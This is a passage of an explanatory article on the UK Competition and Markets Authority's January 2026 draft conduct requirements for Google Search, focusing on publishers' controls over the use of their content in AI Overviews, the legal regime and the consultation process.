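# The UK competition regulator's January 2026 consultation on conduct requirements for Google Search

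## Google Search, AI answers and the content they draw on

On 28 January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, published draft rules for Google Search and invited comments on them. They were the first rules it had drafted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), which lets the CMA set rules for the largest digital firms. Each one is a "conduct requirement": a binding rule on how a firm must behave in an activity where the CMA has given it "strategic market status". Google received that designation for general search in October 2025. Four drafts make up the package that the CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) introduced:

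- The publisher requirement would let website owners keep their content out of Google's AI-written answers without losing ground in ordinary search results, and would make Google explain how it uses that content and credit it. The CMA imposed a broader version on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, most of it took effect on 3 December 2026, and the duty to offer page-by-page control follows on 3 March 2027.
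- The fair ranking requirement would oblige Google to rank search results fairly, explain its approach to the businesses it lists and give them a way to complain. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) records that the regulator imposed the final rule on 17 June 2026.
- The user choice requirement would have Google show people a menu of search engines on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, and make it easier to switch later. It is not yet law. The CMA revised it and consulted again on 23 September under the same title, the CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026), and has been analysing the responses since.
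- The data portability requirement would turn a tool that Google already offers voluntarily, for moving a person's search data to other services, into a legal duty. Saran (2026), in *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*, reported that the CMA had imposed this one alongside fair ranking.

The publisher requirement drew the most attention, and following it takes some knowledge of what Google does with a web page.

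### One page's route through Google

Suppose a small gardening site has a page on pruning wisteria. The site depends on advertising income, so it needs visitors. The CMA would call its owner a "publisher", a term that covers anyone who makes content available on the web, from national newspapers to shops and hobbyists.

Google Search works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, Googlebot, the company's main crawler, finds a web page and downloads its text, images and videos. During indexing, Google's software works out what the page is about and whether it is the main copy or a duplicate, then stores it in a large database called the index. During serving, Google matches a user's query, such as "when should I prune wisteria?", against the index and shows the pages it judges most relevant, taking into account factors like the user's location and device. Each page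 appears as an unpaid link (an "organic listing") with a few lines of preview text, known as a snippet, beneath the title. Google takes no payment for any of this, and the site gives Google a copy of its page and gets visitors in return.

Over roughly the two years before the consultation, Google added AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries on the results page, and AI Mode, a separate view that presents the response as an AI conversation. The CMA calls these "search generative AI features". It uses "broader generative AI services" for Google's AI products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant and the Vertex AI API, through which other firms build on Google's models. Only the first group falls within Google's designation, but both draw on what the CMA calls "Search Content", meaning the material that Googlebot, or any other Google crawler doing the same job, collects from the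 open web for general search.

The wisteria page can enter these AI systems at three points, which the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on the publisher requirement sets apart.

Training comes first, before anyone uses the model. Google adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using huge amounts of content. It trains the Gemini family this way and derives the models behind AI Overviews from that family. The gardening page would be one document among an enormous number. It might make the model very slightly more likely to connect wisteria with pruning in summer and winter, but no reader could trace that back to the site.

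Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job, such as condensing several search results into a short answer. The wisteria page might be used in this training. Google told the CMA that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what current information to display, and so does not create a substitute for anyone's website.

Grounding happens only after the user asks a question. Google retrieves relevant pages from its index, including the gardening page, and gives their content to the model together with the question. The model then writes an answer from that material, advising the user to prune in July or August and again in January or February, with a link to the site. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a plain-language summary from August, describes grounding as "formulating and fact checking" a response. Google said that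 it trains the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode to follow the snippets and links that the search returns, and that a model working from its training alone would be static, often out of date and prone to making things up.

Grounding worries publishers most because a person who reads the two pruning dates in the AI Overview may have no reason to visit the site they came from. The CMA had data from a randomised Google experiment in which clicks to publishers' sites fell when an AI Overview appeared. The CMA withheld the size of the fall from the published paper.

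Grounding is easier to reverse than training. If a publisher withdraws a page, Google can stop retrieving it for later answers. Training changes the model itself, and the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which explain how the regulator reads the final rule, do not require Google to remove content already added to its search AI models. The January draft offered publishers control over grounding in search, and over both training and grounding outside it, but not over training in search. The CMA added training in search, including fine-tuning, in its June decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

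### What a publisher could switch off in January 2026

Googlebot gathers pages for all these purposes in one visit. A site could block the crawler entirely with robots.txt, a text file in the site's root directory that tells crawlers which parts of the site they may visit. Google's *AI features and your website* presents robots.txt as the natural way to control access because "AI is built into Search and integral to how Search functions". A site that wanted to stay in search could use three narrower settings.

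| Setting | Where it works | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| noindex | A tag in the code of each page | The page's listing in search and its use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | All visits to that page from Google Search |
| nosnippet | A tag in the code of each page, with a variant for parts of a page | The text preview and the page's use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The preview that helps people decide to click |
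| Google-Extended | The robots.txt file, for a whole site or a directory | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | No loss of search ranking, by Google's account, but no protection from AI Overviews or AI Mode |

For most publishers, using noindex amounts to leaving Google, because it removes a page from the index and neither the search links nor the AI answers can then show it. The CMA cites an internal document in which an unnamed publisher estimated that losing all organic traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions. Noindex takes effect only when Google next crawls the page. Google offers a separate, faster tool in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, that hides a page temporarily.

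The nosnippet tag looks more promising because it keeps the page's link in search results. For finer control, data-nosnippet hides a chosen passage and max-snippet caps the length of the preview. Google extended nosnippet to AI Mode in March 2025. PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025) quotes Google as saying that the tag stops content from being used as a "direct input" to the AI features, that is, for grounding. Google confirmed to the CMA that it neither builds AI Overviews from pages marked nosnippet nor displays such pages alongside them.

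A publisher could already keep a page out of AI Overviews without losing its link in search results, but the tag that did this also removed the page's ordinary preview. The link then appeared as only a title, among competitors' links that each had two or three lines of description. The CMA thought this was likely to reduce traffic to the page and affect its ranking.

The CMA's published evidence on the size of the loss came from Google itself. In a February 2019 blog post on the EU copyright directive, the company reported research in which showing less detail from publishers' content cut traffic to them by 45%. The CMA treats that reduced display as broadly equivalent to what nosnippet produces today. The figure calls for some caution because it predates AI answers in Google Search, and the effect of removing a preview could be larger or smaller when an AI Overview already occupies the top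 of the page. Google also published the figure during a political argument about copyright. Still, it is hard for the company to disown, and there is little doubt that people click less on links that show them less information. The CMA had newer internal data from Google on the same point but removed it from the public version.

Google-Extended is a robots.txt token, not a separate crawler. Google says it reads the token as an instruction about use, while its existing crawlers fetch the page as before. Google's example blocks a site's archive directory except for one part. Robots.txt suits rules for whole directories but is less convenient for a publisher who wants to decide article by article. The setting does not affect inclusion or ranking in Google Search, so the gardener can use it without becoming less visible there. However, it does not stop Google from using the page in the AI Overview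 on wisteria. In January 2026 it also did not stop Google from using the page to fine-tune models within search, to the extent that Google did so. Several publishers told the CMA that they could not tell which of Google's other products the setting covered.

Many publishers wanted to keep a normal listing with its preview but stay out of the AI answer. No combination of the three allowed the gardener to do this. Google told the CMA that it could technically build such a control. It began testing one on 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed the publisher requirement, and announced the test in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

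### Why publishers could not simply say no

Publishers can in principle block a search engine's crawler if they dislike the terms on which it uses their pages. The CMA's case rests on the claim that, with Google, they have "no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled".

The CMA analysed data from 13 news and press respondents and found that Google Search supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. That figure includes Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. The sample is small and comes from one industry, while the rule protects everyone with a website, and a gardening site or a retailer might depend on Google far more or far less. If a typical publisher in the sample put nosnippet on every page and lost 45% of its Google traffic as a result, it would lose about a sixth of all its referrals (0.45 × 37% ≈ 17%). This is a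 rough calculation, since the two figures come from different years and different data. A publisher that left the index altogether would lose the full 37%.

In the CMA's diagnosis, publishers used to let Google crawl their sites in return for a place in the search results and the clicks that came from it. Google now also uses that permission for AI answers, which can satisfy the reader without a click, and for AI products unrelated to search. A publisher might want to allow the use in search results and refuse the others, but it has to permit crawling to be found at all. The settings that would limit the AI uses were either too damaging to use or did not cover the AI answers in search.

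Google disputes that AI answers are bad for websites. It maintains in its guidance that clicks from results pages with AI Overviews are of higher quality, meaning that those visitors tend to spend more time on the site. That may be true for some publishers, and the CMA's argument does not depend on its being false, because sites that gain from AI Overviews can stay in them. The CMA's concern is that sites that lose have no practical way out, and that sites cannot easily tell whether they gain or lose, because Search Console mixed clicks from the AI features with all other clicks from Google Search.

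The disagreement is over what should count as a choice. If a setting only has to exist, publishers had a choice in nosnippet. The CMA asked instead whether a publisher could use the setting without losing traffic it needs, and nosnippet fails that test even if the true loss today is well below 45%. The CMA's test seems better, because the preview and the AI answer are separate uses and Google said it could build separate controls for them.

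The CMA saw harm beyond lost visits. Rival AI developers cannot obtain content on the same terms as Google because they have no comparable search traffic to offer publishers in return for consent. Publishers struggle to negotiate payment for content they cannot withhold, and over time they may invest less in new work, which would also leave readers worse off. The regulator also thought that Google had too little reason to credit its sources accurately and prominently while those sources could not withdraw their content. It described a new control as an important precondition for publishers to negotiate reasonable terms with Google, but did not expect it to solve all their problems.

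## The law that lets the CMA set rules for a single company

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allowed the CMA to draft rules for Google alone without first showing that Google had broken any law. The idea behind the Act goes back at least to March 2019, when an expert panel under the economist Jason Furman reported to the government that many digital markets tend to "tip" towards a few large firms, which can mean higher prices, less choice and less innovation. The panel recommended a new approach alongside merger control and antitrust enforcement. The CMA then led a taskforce that advised on the design in 2020, and the new regime came into force in January 2025. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), its decision to designate Google, traces this history.

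Under the 2024 Act, the CMA first decides whether to designate a firm, which means deciding whether it is powerful enough in some activity to come under the regime. It later applies a different legal test to decide whether a particular rule is justified.

### How a firm comes to be designated

A firm qualifies only if it, or the corporate group it belongs to, has a yearly turnover above £25 billion worldwide or above £1 billion in the UK. Turnover from every part of the business counts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenues of about £274 billion for 2024, roughly eleven times the global threshold, and its UK revenues were between £10 billion and £20 billion.

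The CMA designates a firm for a "digital activity", not for its whole business. The 2024 Act does not require it to define a market first, as authorities must in most competition cases, often by modelling which products customers would turn to if prices rose. Instead, the CMA describes what the firm does, and it may group activities that work together for one purpose. It grouped Google's general search, which searches the web for information on any subject, with its search advertising, which shows adverts to people searching. The designation does not cover Google's display advertising.

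The firm must also meet two conditions in that activity. It must have "substantial and entrenched market power", which the CMA assesses by looking at least five years ahead and allowing for developments it can expect or foresee. The government's explanatory notes describe the intent as power that is "neither small nor transient", and they do not require proof that it will last the full five years. The firm must also hold "a position of strategic significance", for which one of these is enough:

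- The firm has reached a significant size or scale in the activity.
- A significant number of other firms use the activity in their own business.
- The firm's position would let it extend its market power to a range of other activities.
- The firm's position lets it determine or substantially influence how other firms behave.

The government wanted both conditions because a firm can be big and have many users without there being any competition problem.

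The CMA has nine months to investigate, and it must consult the public on its proposed decision. Missing the deadline has the same legal effect as deciding not to designate. A designation lasts five years, though the CMA can reopen it at any time and revoke it if conditions change.

Designation does not imply wrongdoing and imposes no conduct requirement by itself. The CMA must justify each rule separately, and it may decide that a rule is unnecessary. It also designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, and in February 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments from both companies instead of imposing rules. These cover matters such as how the companies review and rank apps, according to *The tiger awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe. *The UK digital markets regime in action*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that such commitments lack the legal standing of conduct requirements, though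 the CMA could impose formal rules if the companies break their commitments.

### What the CMA found about Google

The CMA opened its investigation into Google Search, the first under the new regime, on 14 January 2025. Its *SMS Decision Notice* is dated 10 October 2025, three days before the statutory deadline given on the CMA's public case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*. Some trade reports have the date wrong. PPC Land's *CMA designates Google with strategic market status following investigation*, for example, gives it as 30 September 2025. The designation runs from 11 October 2025 until 10 October 2030.

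The evidence on Google's present position is strong. Google has handled more than 90% of UK queries to traditional search engines for at least 15 years, and its largest rival, Microsoft's Bing, has less than 5%. More than 200,000 UK firms together spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in 2024. The CMA based its finding of strategic significance on both Google's scale and the number of businesses that rely on it, although either ground would have been enough.

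It was harder to judge whether that position would last, because people had begun asking AI assistants questions. ChatGPT received between one and two billion queries in the UK in June 2025. Google Search received five to ten a day for each person in the country, or roughly 10 to 20 billion a month. ChatGPT therefore had between a twentieth and a fifth of Google's volume, and many of its queries were requests for drafting or advice that nobody would type into a search engine. The CMA tried to isolate the queries that competed with search by counting only those the assistant answered with the help of web search. Google's share was still above 90% with those included.

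The CMA concluded that Google's position would probably last at least five years. It pointed to Google's control of Android and Chrome, through which many people reach a search engine, and to the large payments that make Google the default on Apple devices. Google also receives far more queries than its rivals and can use them to improve its results, and its advertising income pays for further investment. Many of these barriers would hold back AI assistants too, and Google was adding AI answers to its own search page.

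This forecast is less certain than the finding about the present. Fifteen years of market share data from before AI assistants are weak evidence of how quickly people might change their habits now, and the CMA acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about how use of the assistants would develop. The power to revoke a designation matters because of this uncertainty.

### Why AI Overviews are covered and Gemini is not

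The designation covers Google Search however people reach it, and all the information it returns, including AI Overviews, AI Mode, the "Top Stories" panel and the Discover feed. A query counts as general search whether Google replies with a list of links or a written summary.

The decision on the Gemini assistant was harder. Gemini uses Google Search results as one of many inputs, and some people use it much as they would a search engine. The CMA found the evidence mixed and the market for AI assistants small, new and fast-changing, so it left Gemini out of the designation for the time being. In its July response to the proposed decision, Google (2025) agreed that the designation should cover the AI features in search but not Gemini. It objected to the CMA's plan to reassess Gemini on "unknown and unknowable criteria".

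Google's complaint is partly fair, because the CMA said only that it might act on further evidence about how people use Gemini, which gives the company little to plan around. But a fixed threshold would be hard to set for a product that changes so quickly. The regulator has said it would consult publicly before adding Gemini to the list of covered products. It could also open a further investigation into an activity "similar or connected" to search. *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, expects this route to become relevant as products like Gemini evolve.

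### How the CMA makes a conduct requirement

Each conduct requirement must serve at least one of three statutory objectives, all of which concern "users or potential users" of the designated activity:

- **Fair dealing:** the firm treats users fairly, and they can interact with it on reasonable terms.
- **Open choices:** users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other companies.
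- **Trust and transparency:** users have the information they need to understand the service and its terms, and to make informed decisions about whether and how to deal with the firm.

A "user" here can be a company as well as an individual, and "using" a service includes interacting with it indirectly. A publisher whose pages appear in Google's results is therefore a user of Google Search, even if its staff never search with it. Without this broad definition, the CMA could hardly have based a rule for publishers on these objectives.

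The requirement must also belong to one of thirteen types. Section 20 of the Act, *Permitted types of conduct requirement*, contains five things the CMA may oblige a firm to do:

- trade on fair and reasonable terms
- handle complaints and disputes effectively
- give users clear, relevant and accurate information about the activity
- explain changes that are likely to affect users materially, and give reasonable notice of them
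- present options and default settings so that users can decide in their own best interests

The law also lets the CMA prevent eight kinds of conduct. A rule can stop a designated firm from discriminating between users, favouring its own products, using data unfairly, or pushing users of one product to use another alongside it. It can stop the firm from limiting how people use the designated service, making that service work badly with other companies' products, or restricting people's use of those products. It can also stop the firm from carrying out its other activities in ways likely to strengthen its hold on the designated one.

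The CMA cannot change the list of thirteen types of conduct requirement. Only ministers can, and Parliament has to approve the change. In practice the list restricts the CMA less than it appears to, because types such as "trade on fair and reasonable terms" could cover a great deal.

Before imposing a rule, the CMA must consult the public and consider the likely benefits for consumers, direct or indirect, but the Act sets no minimum benefit. Most of the publisher requirement's benefits would be indirect. The CMA expects it to lead to better web content, and to better AI services as competition becomes more even. Clearer credit for sources would help readers more directly, by letting them check an AI answer.

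The CMA works through each proposal in three steps. It defines the aim, looks for a rule that would achieve it effectively, and then asks whether that rule is proportionate. Proportionality has four parts:

1. The rule is effective in achieving its aim.
2. It is no more onerous than it needs to be. The CMA declined to require separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode partly because it had seen no evidence that its aim required them.
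3. It is the least onerous option where several would work equally well. Under this heading the CMA compared its publisher rule with making Google run separate crawlers.
4. Its disadvantages are not disproportionate to the aim. The CMA does not usually try to put exact figures on these effects, and weighs their rough size using whatever evidence it has.

The choice of aim matters because all four parts refer back to it. Google argued, for example, that a control over fine-tuning had nothing to do with the concern about lost visits to websites. That would have been a serious objection if the CMA had aimed only to protect those visits. But its aim was to give publishers sufficient control over Google's use of their Search Content in generative AI, and fine-tuning is one such use.

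The CMA may publish interpretative notes alongside a conduct requirement. These notes guide the firm but do not bind it as the requirement does. Google may take a different approach if it can show the CMA that it complies with the requirement.

Google therefore has more room to depart from a detail in the notes than from one in the rule. In January 2026 the CMA put page-by-page control over AI answers in the draft notes, so Google could have tried to show that some other arrangement gave publishers "effective controls". In June the CMA moved page-by-page control into the rule, which removed that option.

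### The draft publisher requirement, paragraph by paragraph

The CMA based the January draft on two objectives, "fair dealing" and "trust and transparency". It applied these objectives to the rule as a whole but assigned the permitted types of conduct requirement to individual paragraphs. The table below lists the types the CMA assigned, and the match between paragraphs and objectives is an inference from the wording. Paragraph 1 contains only definitions.

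| Draft paragraph | What Google would have had to do | Objective | Permitted type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offer effective controls over grounding in search, and over training and grounding outside it | Fair dealing | Not pushing users of one product to use another, section 20(3)(d) |
| 3 | Keep the controls up to date, not penalise publishers in search for using them, and not get round them by acquiring the content elsewhere | Fair dealing | Same as paragraph 2 |
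| 4 | Explain how it uses Search Content for training and grounding, and what the controls do | Trust and transparency | Clear information, section 20(2)(c), and fair presentation of options, section 20(2)(e) |
| 5 | Give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers | Trust and transparency | Clear information, section 20(2)(c) |
| 6 | Take reasonable steps to credit sources sufficiently, and explain how it does so and how it checks the accuracy of AI answers | Trust and transparency | Clear information, section 20(2)(c) |

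Paragraphs 2 and 3 fall under section 20(3)(d), which deals with tying, where a firm makes people take one of its products in order to get another. The example in the explanatory notes is an app store and a payment service. The CMA argues that Google does something similar to publishers, because the crawling they have to allow for search also supplies its AI products. Since "using" a service includes indirect interaction, the owner of the gardening site counts as a user of those products too, and Google in effect requires her to take part in its AI services if she wants a place in search.

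The rule can also reach Gemini, which is outside the designation, for the same reason. A conduct requirement governs how the firm behaves "in relation to" the designated activity. Here, that behaviour is Google's use of pages it collected for search, which remain Search Content wherever Google uses them afterwards. The CMA was concerned that Google could use its strength in search to gain an advantage in AI markets outside search.

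The rule only partly covers Gemini, though. Under the draft, the gardener could keep the page that Googlebot collected out of Gemini's training and grounding. But she could not require Google to credit her site in Gemini or report how many people clicked through from there, because the paragraphs on figures and credit applied only to AI features within search. The final rule has the same limit.

Paragraph 6 fits its permitted type least well. It requires Google to explain how it credits its sources, which is plainly a duty to provide information, but also to credit them properly, which is about how Google designs its AI answers. The second duty fits the type more easily if the user is the person searching, since a link to the source is information about where an answer came from. But the CMA described the information as being for publishers.

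The final rule, in the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, has the same two objectives and the same three permitted types of requirement, although the CMA renumbered and widened the paragraphs. The *Fair ranking CR notice* also has the objectives of fair dealing and of trust and transparency, but it uses a different permitted type, the duty to explain changes and give notice of them.

### The case for and against rules written for one firm

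The European Union's Digital Markets Act instead contains a fixed list of obligations, which apply to a company once the European Commission has designated it as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service. The Commission designated Alphabet in September 2023 for Google Search, among other services. Unlike the CMA, it did not then have to draft each obligation and show that it was proportionate.

The EU approach is faster once a firm is designated, and companies can read the obligations in advance. Google already shows choice screens in the EU under the Digital Markets Act, while the UK's version is still a proposal. The CMA imposed its first requirement on Google almost eight months after designation, and publishers waited another six months for most of it to take effect.

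The UK approach makes it easier to respond to a specific new problem. The EU adopted its list in 2022, before AI Overviews existed, whereas the CMA could write a rule about grounding and fine-tuning, then revise it after hearing from publishers and Google. It can vary or revoke the rule later without new legislation.

Rules for a single firm do not bind its competitors. The International Centre for Law and Economics, a research group, told the CMA that the publisher requirement risked creating two tiers of obligation, with Google needing publishers' effective consent for grounding and other AI developers subject only to general copyright law. Google also said it could face heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals. The CMA replied that the rule addresses problems that come from Google's position in search and is independent of the government's work on AI and copyright.

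The CMA has the stronger argument as long as its account of the market holds. A publisher can block another AI company's crawler without losing its place in Google's results, so it can refuse that company in a way that it cannot refuse Google. The unequal treatment would be harder to defend if AI assistants began sending publishers so many visitors that blocking the assistants' crawlers would also seriously harm them. Even then, the CMA would have to investigate and designate a company such as OpenAI before it could extend the rule to it.

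## How the consultation was run and what followed

The 2024 Act required the CMA to consult before imposing any rule on Google but let it choose which subjects to address first. The CMA made that choice in June 2025, seven months before it published any drafts and while it was still deciding whether to designate Google.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | The CMA opens its investigation into Google Search |
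| 24 June 2025 | It proposes to designate Google and publishes a roadmap of possible rules |
| 10 October 2025 | It designates Google |
| 28 January 2026 | It publishes four draft requirements for comment |
| 9 to 12 February | It holds four online roundtables |
| 25 February | Written responses are due by 5pm |
| 18 March | It publishes the first responses, and Google announces work on a new opt-out |
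| 25 March and 20 May | It publishes further responses |
| 3 June | It imposes the publisher requirement |
| 17 June | It imposes the fair ranking and data portability requirements |
| 23 September | It opens a second consultation on user choice, with a deadline of 9 October |
| 26 October | It publishes the responses to the second consultation |

### The June 2025 roadmap

The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, announced the idea of a roadmap in a speech in March 2025, according to the CMA's case page. The roadmap, which the Act does not require, was meant to give Google and other businesses some warning of what might be coming. By June the CMA had heard from about 150 parties and held roundtables with publishers, advertisers and specialised search services, which search for one kind of thing, such as flights or hotels.

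The CMA ranked the possible measures using the five considerations that guide all its discretionary work. It looked at how much good a measure was likely to do, whether it fitted the CMA's strategy and the government's priorities, whether another body was better placed to act, how likely the measure was to go wrong, and how much staff time it would take. The CMA called the four highest-ranked measures "Category 1", and they became the four drafts of January 2026.

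The CMA chose these measures because it saw a strong case for action and thought it could move quickly, though they were not necessarily the ones that would most weaken Google's hold on search. Several built on existing Google practices, such as showing choice screens to some Android users in the UK. The publisher measure required more new design work because none of Google's existing settings was adequate.

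The CMA planned to consult in autumn 2025, shortly after designation. It published the drafts about three and a half months after designating Google.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Much of the evidence behind the drafts came from formal information requests (RFIs) that the CMA sent to Google and to publishers. A company decides for itself what to put in a consultation response, whereas an RFI can obtain documents that its staff wrote for other purposes.

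The CMA obtained internal experiment results from Google, as well as papers on the accuracy of AI Overviews and estimates of what remedies would cost. Publishers supplied data on where their visitors came from and internal projections of what they would lose without Google. The CMA's estimate of how much news publishers rely on Google for visitors, for example, comes from replies to the CMA's requests.

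### What the CMA published on 28 January

The CMA published a 17-page introduction and one document for each proposed rule: 71 pages on publishers, 60 on user choice, 45 on fair ranking and 31 on data portability. Each document set out the draft requirement and draft interpretative notes, then the CMA's provisional analysis and its first thoughts on how Google should report on its compliance, and ended with questions.

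The CMA had already discussed the proposals with Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The Act requires the CMA to consult certain other regulators when its rules might overlap with their work.

Respondents could comment on anything, but the CMA asked for particular help with seven points on the publisher requirement:

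- the benefits and risks of separate controls over training and grounding in Google's AI products outside search
- the benefits and risks of letting publishers use Google-Extended page by page
- whether Google should report figures for each AI feature in search separately
- how Google could best show publishers the quality of the clicks they get from AI answers
- whether publishers should have an easier way to tell Google why they had blocked their content
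- what information would help to explain how Google credits its sources and how accurate its AI answers are
- how far the rule would really benefit consumers

None of the seven consultation questions covered whether the opt-out should apply to the training or fine-tuning of models within search. The CMA had also invited general comments, and many respondents used them to raise fine-tuning. The CMA then added both training and fine-tuning to the final rule.

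### Four roundtables

Two weeks into the consultation, CMA staff explained each draft requirement at an online meeting and took questions. The two meetings on 11 February were the largest. The CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR Roundtable* (2026) lists 43 businesses, 10 trade associations and an academic institution, and its *Proposed Fair Ranking CR Roundtable* (2026) lists 43 businesses and 7 trade associations. The meeting on user choice, on 9 February, was attended by 30 businesses, 2 trade associations, a consumer organisation and an academic institution. The smallest meeting, on data portability, was held on 12 February with 19 businesses and one trade association, according to the CMA's *Proposed Data Portability CR Roundtable* (2026). These figures cannot be added to give a total number of participants, because an organisation could attend more than one meeting.

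The published notes identify speakers only by type, such as "a search engine" or "an advocacy group", but they show where the CMA had not made up its mind. In the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR Roundtable* (2026), for instance, a publishers' trade association asks whether AI services would qualify for the choice screen, and the CMA replies that it does not want to prejudge this. That question later became a main reason the CMA consulted again.

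### Who responded

The CMA gave respondents four weeks to comment on more than 200 pages. That is a short time, although most respondents would have needed to read only the parts that affected them, and many had been giving the CMA evidence for a year. Companies with legal departments were better placed to meet the deadline than owners of small websites.

By 20 May the CMA had published 80 documents from 72 respondents, some of whom wrote separately about different rules. The grouping below is approximate because it relies on the respondents' names.

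| Type of respondent | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers, broadcasters and bodies representing them | 18 | BBC, Financial Times, News Media Association |
| Businesses that rely on search listings, and their trade bodies | 12 | Skyscanner, Trainline, UK Hospitality |
| Google and other technology companies | 9 | DuckDuckGo, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Companies and groups working on data portability | 3 | Datapods, Gener8 |
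| Industry groups, think tanks, academics, advisers, and consumer and campaign groups | 14 | Computer and Communications Industry Association, Knight-Georgetown Institute, Which? |
| Individuals and others | 5 | Three named individuals, Emerge, Sony |
| Anonymous | 11 | At least one is a publisher |

Publishers and their representatives are the largest identifiable group of respondents. Many of them belong to the news industry, although the publisher requirement protects anyone with a website. Ordinary users of Google Search are represented only by a few consumer groups and individuals. The number of responses on each side is therefore a poor guide to how the public would weigh the benefits of AI answers against the harm to websites.

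Google's response was the longest, at 58 pages. In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), dated the day of the deadline, the company supported the Act's objectives but argued that some of the requirements, as drafted, would have disproportionate effects. On 18 March, when the CMA published the first responses, Google (2026) announced in a public statement that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search. The CMA discussed those plans with Google while reviewing the responses.

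The last response to be published, from the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, appeared on 20 May. Other respondents had only two weeks to read it before the publisher decision. The CMA still took it into account, and the June decision cites it by page number. That decision sets out who argued what on each disputed point and how the CMA replied, so a reader can trace most of the changes to particular responses.

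### What the CMA blanked out

The evidence from the information requests is much harder to check. Under section 244 of the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA has to consider the public interest, the harm that disclosure could do to a business or an individual, and how far disclosure is necessary. It marks each omission with empty brackets and sometimes gives a range instead of an exact figure.

The most important detail the CMA removed is how much clicks fell in Google's randomised experiment on AI Overviews. It also removed the end of a footnote about what the experiment does not take into account, and the split of visits between the links inside an AI Overview and the ordinary links below it. A footnote on Google's internal documents breaks off after the words "in updating the Google-Extended description".

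Redactions also make it harder to compare costs and benefits. The CMA put the direct cost of the draft publisher rule at "up to £40 million" a year and its illustrative benefits at £32 million to £111 million. It said the cost estimate fell within the range of benefits, so the hidden figure must be between £32 million and £40 million. The cost could therefore equal or exceed the lowest estimate of the benefits. The CMA still expected the benefits to be greater, because it had assumed high costs and left out several benefits. But it withheld the largest single cost, the initial work to build the new control, and without that figure outsiders can't judge how cautious the cost assumption was.

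Publishers asked for confidentiality too. The CMA's footnotes often cite several publishers with every name removed, so readers cannot tell whether they were national newspapers or small specialist sites. One unnamed publisher's consultation response, *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services*, begins with a numbered paragraph containing only the word "CONFIDENTIAL".

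Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Companies would be less forthcoming if they expected rivals to read their internal documents, and publishers may not want to criticise Google openly when they depend on it for visitors. The missing experimental result is harder to justify. The CMA gave ranges for Google's daily queries and for some of its costs, and it could have done the same for the loss of clicks. Google has the exact figure, but publishers don't, and a broad range would have helped them decide whether to opt out.

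### Why the decisions came at different times

Each requirement has its own legal notice, so the CMA did not have to wait until all four were ready. It gave no specific reason for imposing the publisher requirement two weeks before the next two, saying only in its 3 June announcement that further action on Google Search would follow in the coming weeks. Google's plans may have added some urgency. On 19 May the company had announced a further expansion of AI in search, including AI agents, and the CMA stressed that the new requirement would apply to those changes.

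On 17 June the CMA gave Google three months to comply with the data portability requirement and six months, until mid-December 2026, to comply with the fair ranking requirement.

In its September announcement, the CMA said user choice had taken longer because of the rapid growth in people searching with services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and because of feedback from publishers, search companies and consumer groups. It now proposed changes that included admitting AI assistants to the choice screen if they met certain criteria. The CMA evidently thought these changes large enough to need a new round of consultation. It had not consulted the public again before extending the publisher opt-out to training in search, a change that respondents to the first consultation had pressed for.

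The second consultation lasted 16 days. Google sent a 36-page response, and other respondents included Microsoft, the Guardian and the search companies DuckDuckGo and Ecosia. The CMA published the responses on 26 October and expects to make a final decision by the end of 2026.

### What the CMA left for later

The CMA left some of the roadmap's measures out of the January package. In a blog post on the day of the launch, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), it explained what would happen to many of them but set few dates.

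- Fair terms for publishers' content, including payment, would wait for 12 months while the CMA watched the effect of the first measures. It has since become more willing to move early. Cardell told a House of Lords committee in July that the CMA was ready to bring this work forward if the publisher requirement did not secure a fair exchange of value.
- Specific protection for specialised search services, such as travel and shopping comparison sites that compete with Google's own, would depend partly on how well the fair ranking rule worked. The CMA was also watching an EU investigation into whether Google favours its own services.
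- Clearer information for advertisers about where their adverts appear and how Google's advertising auctions work was due for attention from the first half of 2026. The blog post did not mention it separately.
- Limits on Google's deals to be the default search engine, and duties to share search data with rivals or give them access to its advertising system, overlapped with a US government case against Google. The US court gave its final judgment on remedies in December 2025, and in January the CMA was assessing what it meant for the UK.
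- Controls on the number and price of search adverts, broad limits on sharing data between Google's services, and new consumer controls over personal data would not come up before the second half of the designation, which begins in April 2028. The CMA thought price controls in particular would be complex and could distort the market. It added that a low priority did not mean it had found no problem.

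## The opt-out from AI answers in search

In January 2026, Google had no setting that could keep a page out of AI Overviews without affecting its ordinary search listing, including the preview. Paragraph 2(b) of the draft publisher requirement would have required Google to build one, and paragraph 3 set rules meant to stop Google from undermining it.

### The January wording

The CMA divided the two paragraphs into five duties and explained its reading of each in the draft interpretative notes.

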